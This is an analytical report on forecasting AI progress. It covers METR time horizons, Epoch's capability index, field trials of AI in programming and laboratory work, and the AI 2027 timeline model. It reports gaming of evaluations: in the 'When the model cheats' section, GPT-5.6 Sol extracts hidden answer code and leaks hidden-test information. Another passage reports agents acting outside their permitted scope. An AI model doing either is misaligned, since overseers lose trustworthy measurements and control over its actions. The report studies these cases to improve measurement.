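Costa wanted to forecast AI milestones from public data but found that the data didn't support the analysis, so he audited the public record up to 12 August 2026 for 62 AI systems that he selected. Only seven had both a published estimate of training compute and a 50% time horizon from METR. AI companies have become secretive about compute, and estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed system from 2026 in his sample. All 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had compute estimates but no time horizons. His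 record therefore has only seven data points for studying how compute affects time horizons, none from 2026.

The measurements also come from few sources. METR produced 52 (73.2%) of the 71 substantive quantitative results in the record. Costa calculates that the results are as concentrated as if they came from 1.85 equally large sources. He worries that because METR's results all share the same tasks and methods, an error in those could affect every result. He isn't criticising METR, whose documentation made his analysis possible.

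The 73.2% probably overstates this concentration. METR reports two time horizons for each of 26 systems, one at 50% success and one at 80%, which makes 52 results. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share to 26 out of 45, or 58%. Costa also chose his sample partly to compare compute with time horizons, so METR was bound to feature heavily. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Costa acknowledges that its percentages describe his sample, not all AI evaluation.

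Costa also examined what happens when a new version of a test replaces an old one. Ideally, testers would run enough of the same models on both versions to convert the old scores. He found six systems with scores on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In raw percentages, each point gained on MMLU corresponded to about 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro. But on a log-odds scale (the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer), gains on the two tests were almost equal, with a ratio of 0.98. Whether progress looks faster on the newer test therefore depends on the scale. Six systems are also too few to establish either ratio with confidence. Costa estimated that detecting a 10% departure from equal gains would take 23 systems, if their scores were as varied and noisy as those of these six.

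Costa concludes that forecasting is still possible, but that forecasters should publish the test version, harness, budget and judge along with the date they predict. He also recommends regularly rerunning a fixed set of open-weight models. Because those models don't change, any change in their scores would come from the test or the way testers run it.

### Putting models and tests on one scale

Forecasters have a partial remedy for saturation. Ho and colleagues, whose method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimate the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. They adapted the idea from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. The formula is

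score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*s* × (*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is a slope that depends on how widely the difficulty of the benchmark's tasks varies. This is a logistic, or S-shaped, curve. If capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. A much more capable model scores close to 100%, and a much less capable one close to zero.

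Suppose there are three models and two tests, both with a slope of 1. The zero point is arbitrary, so we can set the easy test's difficulty at 0. Model A scores 73% on the easy test, which corresponds to a capability of 1, because 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−1)) = 0.73. Model B scores 88% on it, so its capability is 2. Model B also scores 27% on the hard test. That is the expected score when capability is 1 below difficulty, so the hard test's difficulty is 3. Model C takes only the hard test and scores 73%, so its capability is 4.

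| Model | Capability | Easy test (difficulty 0) | Hard test (difficulty 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 73% | 12% (predicted) |
| B | 2 | 88% | 27% |
| C | 4 | 98% (predicted) | 73% |

Models A and C both scored 73%, but on different tests. Because model B took both tests, the method can compare A with C, and it places C three units ahead. Epoch AI can therefore track progress over years in which many individual benchmarks came into and fell out of use, and look for changes of pace such as the apparent acceleration in 2024.

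The connection can also spread errors. If model B's developer had trained it specially for the hard test and raised its score there from 27% to 50%, the hard test's estimated difficulty would fall from 3 to 2. Model C's estimated capability would then fall from 4 to 3, although model C had not changed. One such case distorts the estimates less when many models connect each pair of tests. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

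Saturated tests still provide little information. On a test with 41 questions and a slope of 1, going from 20 correct answers to 21 raises the implied capability by about 0.1. Going from 39 to 40 raises it by about 0.7, so one careless mistake near the top changes the estimate about seven times as much as one near the middle. When a test is new and nearly every model scores close to zero, the method tends to overestimate how hard the test is.

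The combined scale does better than most single tests at predicting other measurements. Ho and colleagues found that it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. Among the 18 benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison, the median was 62%, and SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average. This is some evidence that the scale measures an ability that many tests share. But METR's tasks are also tests, mostly of software skills, so the agreement doesn't show that the scale predicts performance outside tests.

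The method also cannot correct for the choice of tests. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that many benchmarks lack realism. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering both doubles its influence on the index. Results from outside Epoch AI come from different harnesses, which also affect the index. The units are hard to interpret because no list of tasks corresponds to a capability score of 3.

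A single number also hides differences between models. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra has the highest general index, 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra scores 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone, but on software benchmarks alone Fable 5.1 leads with 167 and Astra scores 164. A forecaster estimating when AI will automate programming would do better to follow the software index, even though it covers fewer tests and is therefore more affected by flaws in each one.

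## What test scores miss about AI at work and in use

Even a flawless software benchmark would measure how well AI solves test problems, not how much more software people produce with its help. High scores can therefore lead forecasters to expect large effects at work that don't happen. A new use of AI can also spread widely without affecting any score that forecasters follow.

Measurements of AI's effects are much rarer than test scores. Of the 71 quantitative results in the record that Costa audited, 62 are benchmark scores and only four come from field experiments, which test AI in real working conditions.

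### Experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 programmers. They worked on 246 real tasks in large public software projects, to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models in early 2025.

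| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on working time |
|---|---|
| Economists, forecasting the result | 39% shorter |
| Machine-learning experts, forecasting the result | 38% shorter |
| The programmers, before the tasks | 24% shorter |
| The programmers, after the study | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

The machine-learning experts' forecast implies that a task that takes an hour without AI would take 37 minutes with it, but the measured result implies 71 minutes. These experts could earn up to $50 or $100 for an accurate answer, so they had a reason to think carefully. The programmers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, but they were wrong about whether AI would help.

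Screen recordings showed programmers spending less time writing code and more time instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They also knew their projects well and had knowledge the AI lacked, such as unwritten conventions. In separate early tests on some of the same projects, AI agents working alone often implemented the core functionality correctly but left out documentation or tests. A benchmark that checks only core functionality would count that as a success, even though a programmer would still have to finish the work.

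The trial covered few people and an unusual kind of work. Becker and colleagues say their result is compatible with large time savings on small new projects or unfamiliar code. METR (2025) worried readers would conclude that AI tools weren't useful in general, especially since its own tests had shown AI completing tasks that take people one to two hours.

A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten programmers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), while the 47 new programmers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

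METR considers these results unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, perhaps partly because METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

A trial can miss a large effect if programmers leave out the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand or two with AI. AI would cut the total from 65 hours to 47, a saving of 28%. If the programmer keeps the long task out of the trial, the results will show no saving. METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but says its data are very weak evidence of how much.

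### From code to finished software

Company records cover more people than trials do, and for longer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it joins the product. The average active developer wrote 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then the leading models included Claude Opus 4.6, about a year newer than those in METR's first trial.

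AI doesn't account for the whole increase, because other things at the company changed too. He et al. compared developers with their colleagues in the same month and estimate that AI multiplied output by about 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two other methods gave average gains after adoption of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The team thinks these methods understate a benefit that grows with practice. The tools weren't randomly assigned, and the company didn't limit spending per developer, so the team treats its estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

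The study may also help explain METR's first result. Developers' output rose by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The programmers METR studied worked on projects that were ten years old on average.

Writing more code created more work for reviewers. The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and its number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Given the growth in pull requests, this implies that the number without such a comment roughly quadrupled. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure wouldn't reveal code that becomes hard to maintain a year later.

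In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Their data from 2022 to 2026 cover three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table gives the combined effect.

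| Stage | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of code changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits, a measure of coding activity, rose by 140% and releases by 30% when agents that work alone are left out, which is a large gap. The usual summary gives 180% for commits, but that figure includes those agents, while the 30% for releases does not. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for these agents because they can't release software directly.

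The gap widens further when software reaches customers. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four major app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any marketplace. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need time to find them. The data don't show which explanation is right, and they exclude software that companies write for their own use. Developers also chose when to adopt AI, so even careful matching may not remove every difference between adopters and others.

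### Novices in a laboratory

AI has also scored better than experts on written tests of biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI would help beginners do practical work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on a series of tasks. The study randomly gave 77 of them access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. The models included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available during the study.

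The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five with the internet only (6.6%) succeeded. The group with language models got further through most of the individual steps. More of its members also succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), although that difference wasn't quite statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because video shows hand movements better than text does.

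Subject experts and superforecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with language models and 12% without. They clearly overestimated how many beginners would finish, but they may not have overestimated AI's relative benefit. Their forecasts imply that language models would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. With only nine successes in total, the trial can't rule out that the models substantially helped or substantially hindered beginners. It also can't show what later models would do, or what beginners with more practice at using AI could achieve.

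In both METR's first trial and the laboratory study, forecasters expected AI to help people much more than the researchers measured. Forecasters have recently made the opposite mistake on benchmarks, often predicting scores that were too low.

### When one step remains

Even in a simple job, AI can improve quickly without much effect on output, and then the effect can arrive suddenly. Suppose each product takes five steps of one hour each, and five people each work 40 hours a week. AI takes over the steps one at a time and does them instantly at no cost.

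| Steps automated | Products a week if people can switch steps | Products a week if each person stays at one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 50 | 40 |
| 2 | 67 | 40 |
| 3 | 100 | 40 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 |
| 5 | not limited by labour | not limited by labour |

The score on a benchmark that tested all five steps would rise by 20 percentage points with each step AI learned to do. If people can't switch steps, output doesn't change until AI can do the last one. Even if they can, most of the increase comes late. Real workplaces fall between the two columns. At the company that He and colleagues studied, some developers took on more reviewing, but the number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the amount of code.

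Demirer and colleagues' estimates allow a less extreme version. They describe how easily more output from one stage can make up for a lack of human effort at the next, using a number called the elasticity of substitution. Theirs is 0.25, which means that the two are poor substitutes. For a single stage, with *A* for the code that AI helps to produce, *H* for the human effort that follows, and equal weights chosen for illustration, the formula is

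output = (½ × *A*^(−3) + ½ × *H*^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If *A* and *H* both start at 1, output is 1. Raising *A* to 2.8 increases output by 24%, and even an unlimited amount of code would increase it by only 26%. But if AI also made the human stage 2.8 times as productive, output would rise from 1.24 to 2.8.

A forecaster who extended the trend in coding would therefore expect a large effect too early, and one who extended the trend in releases could miss it when it came. The jump isn't certain, though, because AI may improve gradually at the last step, and removing one limit can expose another, such as how many apps customers want. A company can also relax the last step before AI is good at it. In He and colleagues' study, the share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with automated review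 rose from about 19% to 84%.

### Abilities that older measures left out

Forecasters can also leave out a step because they assume that machines will never do it. As an example, Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, quotes Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who estimated in 2013 how vulnerable different jobs were to computers. They wrote that what computers can do depends on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency, so computers would do best on problems that people could specify precisely, with measurable criteria for success.

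Deep learning undermined the first part of this assumption. A system trained on huge numbers of examples can learn to write an essay or describe a photograph without anyone writing rules for it. The second part has held up better, though for a different reason. When success is measurable, developers can automatically reward a model for correct answers during training, which may be part of why AI has improved so quickly at mathematics and programming.

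Erdil thinks later forecasters repeated the mistake by assuming that future AI would be a better version of the AI they already had. In the 2010s, some economists described AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction, just before systems that generate text and images became prominent. A 2016 table of AI's abilities by the computer scientist Andrew Ng doesn't include answering questions, generating images or programming.

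He makes the same objection to a 2024 forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu starts with the 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, that language models could affect. He assumes that automating 23% of those would be worth the cost, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks, and that the cost of doing those tasks would fall by about 15%. If new abilities tripled the share of tasks that AI could affect, the forecast would triple too.

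For abilities that AI doesn't yet have, Erdil prefers to start from the resources the human brain needs. He assumes that finding an algorithm as good as the brain's will take between the computation developers have already used, perhaps 10^30 operations, and an upper limit of 10^45 based on evolution. He treats each tenfold increase in that range as equally likely to be enough. If developers use a thousand times more computation by 2030, they will cover three of the 15 steps, which gives them a 20% chance of finding such an algorithm. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, but adds that the true figure should be higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

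This method doesn't need existing benchmarks, but its result depends heavily on the assumed range. Lowering the upper limit to 10^40 would raise the result from 20% to 30%. Also, Erdil's examples come from failed forecasts, so they don't show how often this kind of reasoning would have done better.

Ng's table can't show that nobody foresaw chatbots. Predicting an ability is also different from predicting its use. The milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey were about what AI would be able to do, so someone who dated every one correctly still wouldn't have predicted how quickly ChatGPT would spread. A forecast of mass use would have to predate ChatGPT's launch and give some idea of how many people would use such a product and when.

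Forecasts of AI's behaviour raise a similar problem. In 2026, some AI agents under test acted outside their permitted scope. The question is whether any published forecast had tracked this. A general warning that agents might disobey wouldn't count, because nobody could score it. Benchmark scores can't show whether an agent stayed within its scope either, since it can complete its task and break a rule on the way. Costa recommends measuring what systems tend to do as well as what they can do.

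### Better evidence and its costs

Field trials are the most direct of several ways forecasters can look beyond test scores, and they can reduce disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved much closer together after people learned the results of a laboratory trial and saw one another's forecasts. Because they received both, the change can't be attributed to the trial alone.

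However, trials are slow. The laboratory work ended in August 2025 and the paper is dated February 2026, and companies had released newer models by then. METR's second trial also shows that trials become harder to run as people come to rely on AI.

Faster methods are less reliable. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered that programmers in the first trial had thought AI made them faster when it made them slower. In another study, METR (2026) used a language model to read 5,305 records of its staff's work with a coding agent and estimate how long the tasks would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold across seven people, and the author thinks the true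 increase in productivity was substantially smaller.

Data on adoption and revenue arrive quickly and can reveal uses that nobody designed a test for. But use and revenue can grow much faster than users' output. At He and colleagues' company, monthly spending on one coding tool rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

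Forecasters can also ask people directly about consequences and have them explain their answers. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute did this in a pilot study that asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters about the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress. When the participants imagined that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the superforecasters' median estimate rose from 8% to 18%, close to the experts' 20.5%.

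The experts and superforecasters did not converge on the effects on society. For every event they were asked about, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming that AI progress had sped up threefold, or even tenfold, did not close the gap.

One reason, according to the written explanations, was that the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were divided on this. The misunderstanding could only be found by reading the explanations, which is much easier with 18 people than with the thousands in the large surveys. The questions were also hard to define. To decide whether progress had tripled, a hypothetical panel of experts would have to judge when two very different models were equally valuable. On several questions,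 participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so replacing a few participants could have changed the medians considerably.

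## How trend lines become dates

METR's time horizon is measured in hours of skilled human work, so unlike an ordinary test score it has no ceiling at 100%, and forecasters can extend its rising line to tasks of any length. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, METR extended the seven-month doubling and predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. Forecasters make several choices to get from test runs to such a date, and most of these choices can move it by months or years.

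### Timing people, testing models

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can, then uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. When nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates its length.

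The people METR times have about five years of relevant experience on average but don't know the project, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, so someone who knows the code could often finish a "two-hour task" much sooner. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the people timed are a very small and biased sample of METR's peers.

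Each AI model then attempts every task, usually six to eight times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the task's length in human time, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a 50% chance of success. Because success is fitted against the logarithm of task length, the formula depends on the ratio of *t* to *h*, so going from one hour to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty.

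In March 2026, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. METR's figures also imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so *β* is about 0.6, which gives the following curve.

| Length of task for a person | Chance that Opus 4.6 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |
| 167 hours (a work-month) | 17% |

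The last row is pure extrapolation, because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours. A 50% horizon also describes average success across tasks of that length, and a model's chance on any one of them can be far from even. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on the original suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

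### From doubling time to date

The next step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. A straight line on that plot represents exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

The doubling time calculated from the same two models can change when the test suite changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February 2025 and GPT-5 came out 164 days later. In January 2026, METR (2026) put their horizons at 60 and 214 minutes, which is 1.83 doublings, or one every 89 days. On the previous version of the test suite, their horizons were 56 and 138 minutes, or one doubling every 126 days. Between the two versions, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53.

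METR uses more than two models, so it also has to decide where to start its trend line. Its January table gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The series starting in 2019 still uses results from the old suite for models released before 2023.

The time until AI reaches a target is then

days = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present value)

The logarithm counts how many doublings remain. From 12 hours to a work-month of 167 hours is a factor of 13.9, or 3.8 doublings. Counting from Opus 4.6's release in early February 2026 gives these dates:

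| Doubling time | Days to go | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 338 | early January 2027 |
| 131 days (trend since 2023) | 498 | June 2027 |
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 745 | February 2028 |

This is an illustration, because it combines doubling times from January with a 12-hour starting value from after a correction METR made in March. METR had been using a statistical penalty that made every fitted curve too shallow, and removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

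### Other choices that move the date

If either the starting value or the target is wrong by a factor of two, the date given by the formula moves by exactly one doubling time. The table below keeps the 131-day doubling time and changes one other input at a time.

| Choice | Date |
|---|---|
| 12 hours now, target 167 hours | June 2027 |
| 80% success instead of 50% (70 minutes now) | end of August 2028 |
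| Low end of the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 (5.3 hours) | November 2027 |
| High end of that interval (66 hours) | late July 2026 |
| Only tasks METR has kept private (7 hours 11 minutes) | September 2027 |
| Target of a work-year (2,000 hours) | end of September 2028 |

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes the predicted date more than a year later, and an employee who succeeded only 80% of the time would still be unreliable. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

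The target is just as flexible. A month is about 730 hours if every hour counts, which adds two doublings compared with counting only working hours. This ambiguity affects published forecasts. Ho and colleagues extended their combined benchmark scale to October 2028, converted the result into a time horizon, and got 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30. Their formula converts the score they expect, about 4.4, into roughly 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of continuous time or 48 working weeks. The forecast therefore appears to use calendar weeks, and a reader who assumes working weeks would think it about a quarter as ambitious as it is.

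Most of the uncertainty in the starting value comes from the shortage of long tasks. In the January suite, 31 tasks take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. The other lengths are estimates, and METR's analysis suggests that about one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four. These errors probably inflate the horizons of the best models, because the longest estimates tend to be too high. METR's rough adjustment for this would lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%.

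A few tasks can also change a model's score. Leaving out the public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those problems, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate.

Failing even very short tasks can raise a model's estimated time horizon. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes, and the estimate fell from 12 hours to nine, although that performance would have been better than the real one. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. With enough tasks of 50 or 100 hours, the data would determine the far end of the curve and this effect would mostly disappear.

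In January 2026, one of the main researchers behind METR's measure wrote that many people overstate its precision (METR, 2026). The journalist Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes another METR staff member, David Rein, calling the Opus 4.6 measurement "extremely noisy". Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

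### When the model cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard harness. Cheating means exploiting a bug in the test, or using a method the task forbids, instead of solving the problem. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

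METR's estimate of the horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored those attempts. The lowest figure must come from counting them as failures, and the highest from counting them as successes. If the horizon doubles every 131 days from late June, it reaches a work-month in November 2027 under the first estimate and in early December 2026 under the second. Under the third, the model had already passed a work-month.

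METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a reliable measure of what Sol can do, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The lowest figure may understate Sol's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. The prompt and the harness can also affect how often a model cheats, so the problem of how to score cheating can't be fully separated from the test set-up.

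Forecasters also have to choose which models to include in a trend line. METR doesn't test every leading model, and warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record. Companies also have stronger models than those they release. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues that if one counts only public models, Anthropic's progress on Epoch AI's capability index could look like a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but that it looks more like a lasting acceleration when unreleased models are included. Public release dates are probably the right ones for forecasting when customers will get a capability, but forecasting when AI will start to speed up AI research requires the dates when companies had the models internally, which outsiders rarely know.

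### Straight lines and S-curves

METR assumes a constant doubling time because, in data up to March 2025, exponential growth fitted much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbolic curve, whose doubling time keeps shrinking. METR rejects an S-curve because it has seen no slowdown. Fitting an S-curve to data from its early part is also unreliable, since tiny changes in the data can produce very different ceilings.

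*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) disputed METR's exponential trend. It fitted a simple S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth had already begun to slow. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

That comparison favours the S-curve for two reasons. The S-curve has three adjustable parameters, while the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues also measured errors in minutes, whereas METR fitted its line by minimising errors in the logarithm of the time horizon. In minutes, missing a 170-minute horizon by 10% adds far more to the total error than getting a five-minute horizon completely wrong, so the fit depends almost entirely on the newest models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two curves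 were fitted to minimise different errors, and that they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

Their simple S-curve made a testable prediction that failed within months. An S-curve of this type reaches half its ceiling at its steepest point, which this one placed around June 2025. The best horizons METR had measured around then were about 100 minutes, so the ceiling must be near 200 minutes. In December 2025, METR published a measurement of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same suite, though the interval around that estimate included 200. On a newer suite, Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16. METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable, but no plausible correction would bring both models back near 200 minutes.

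The paper's more elaborate model has held up longer. It treats AI's ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for the reasoning training that companies added from late 2024. Growth in the first was fastest in November 2024, and the model puts the fastest growth in the second in June 2026. Ge and colleagues prove that several staggered S-curves multiplied together can look roughly exponential until the last one levels off. On this view, the trend continues only as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving. METR's exponential is compatible with this view, but extending it means assuming that those breakthroughs will arrive, without specifying what they might be.

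### The curve in AI 2027

The forecast behind the AI 2027 scenario allowed for the trend to speed up. Its timeline model, mainly the work of Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in 2025 and a first doubling that took 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to ordinary exponential growth and another 40% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. They were estimating when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and as cheaply. Lifland thought this required a horizon of about ten years, and Jurkovic about six weeks.

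With shrinking doublings, the time needed for *n* of them is

months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) ÷ 0.1

However large *n* gets, the answer never exceeds 45 months. At that point the horizon becomes infinite.

| Start and target | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to a work-month | 9.4 | 42 months | 28 months |
| 15 minutes to ten work-years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
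| 15 nanoseconds to a work-month | 45.2 | 203 months | 45 months |

The last row illustrates the best-known objection to the model. In 2025 titotal, the computational physicist who criticized the LEAP panel's "23%", pointed out that the present state of AI hardly affects the dates this curve produces. Making the starting horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the work-month by only about 17 months. After 45 months the formula stops producing meaningful numbers.

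Titotal accepted that such a curve might work as a short-range approximation, but thought the forecasters had given little reason to choose it over the many others that grow faster than exponentially. They had also included no uncertainty in two of the most important inputs, the 10% shrinkage and the 15-minute start.

The forecasters gave three arguments for expecting faster-than-exponential growth. First, for people, going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems to need fewer new skills than going from one day to two. Second, horizons had grown faster in 2024 than before. Third, an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so growth must at some point outpace any exponential. Titotal replied that AI has far fewer examples of year-long projects to learn from than of hour-long ones, and that the recent speed-up could be a one-off gain from a new training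 method. The third argument seems strongest to me, but we can't tell from it when the curve starts to bend or by how much.

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication, agreed with parts of it and dropped one of the original arguments. A revised model in June 2025 added uncertainty to the shrinkage, though titotal thought most of the objections still applied. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, Lifland's organisation, replaced it with a model that represents the automation of AI research more explicitly. The new model's date for the full automation of coding was about three years later, mostly because the organisation assumed that AI would speed up research less before then.

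Later measurements have not settled the dispute. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, and a reader replied that the faster curve on an AI 2027 graph reached four hours by the end of 2025. No model came close to four hours by then. But the formula's central values give only about 65 minutes for that date if we count from the scenario's publication in April 2025, so the graph's wrong forecast doesn't refute the formula.

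Ten months after publication, the timeline model's central curves stood at 70 minutes with constant doubling times and 78 minutes with shrinking ones. Opus 4.6 measured about 70 minutes, but the measurement is too noisy to favor either curve. Two months later the curves stood at 95 and 115 minutes, and Mythos Preview was already at around three hours. On this measure AI has outpaced both curves, even though the scenario as a whole ran behind schedule in 2025. The two curves don't clearly separate until towards the end of 2026, when they reach about 5 and 12 hours.

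### Longer tasks and real work

By autumn 2026, the task suite behind the trend line had almost run out of tasks hard enough to test new models. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September on five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of judging conceptual arguments. Researchers can learn a lot about a model from five demanding tasks, but they need more to place it on the trend line.

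METR followed with a larger update on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The updated plot includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, while models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article says the original plot showed a doubling every four months, but the original paper gave a figure of seven months, with a possible speed-up from 2024.

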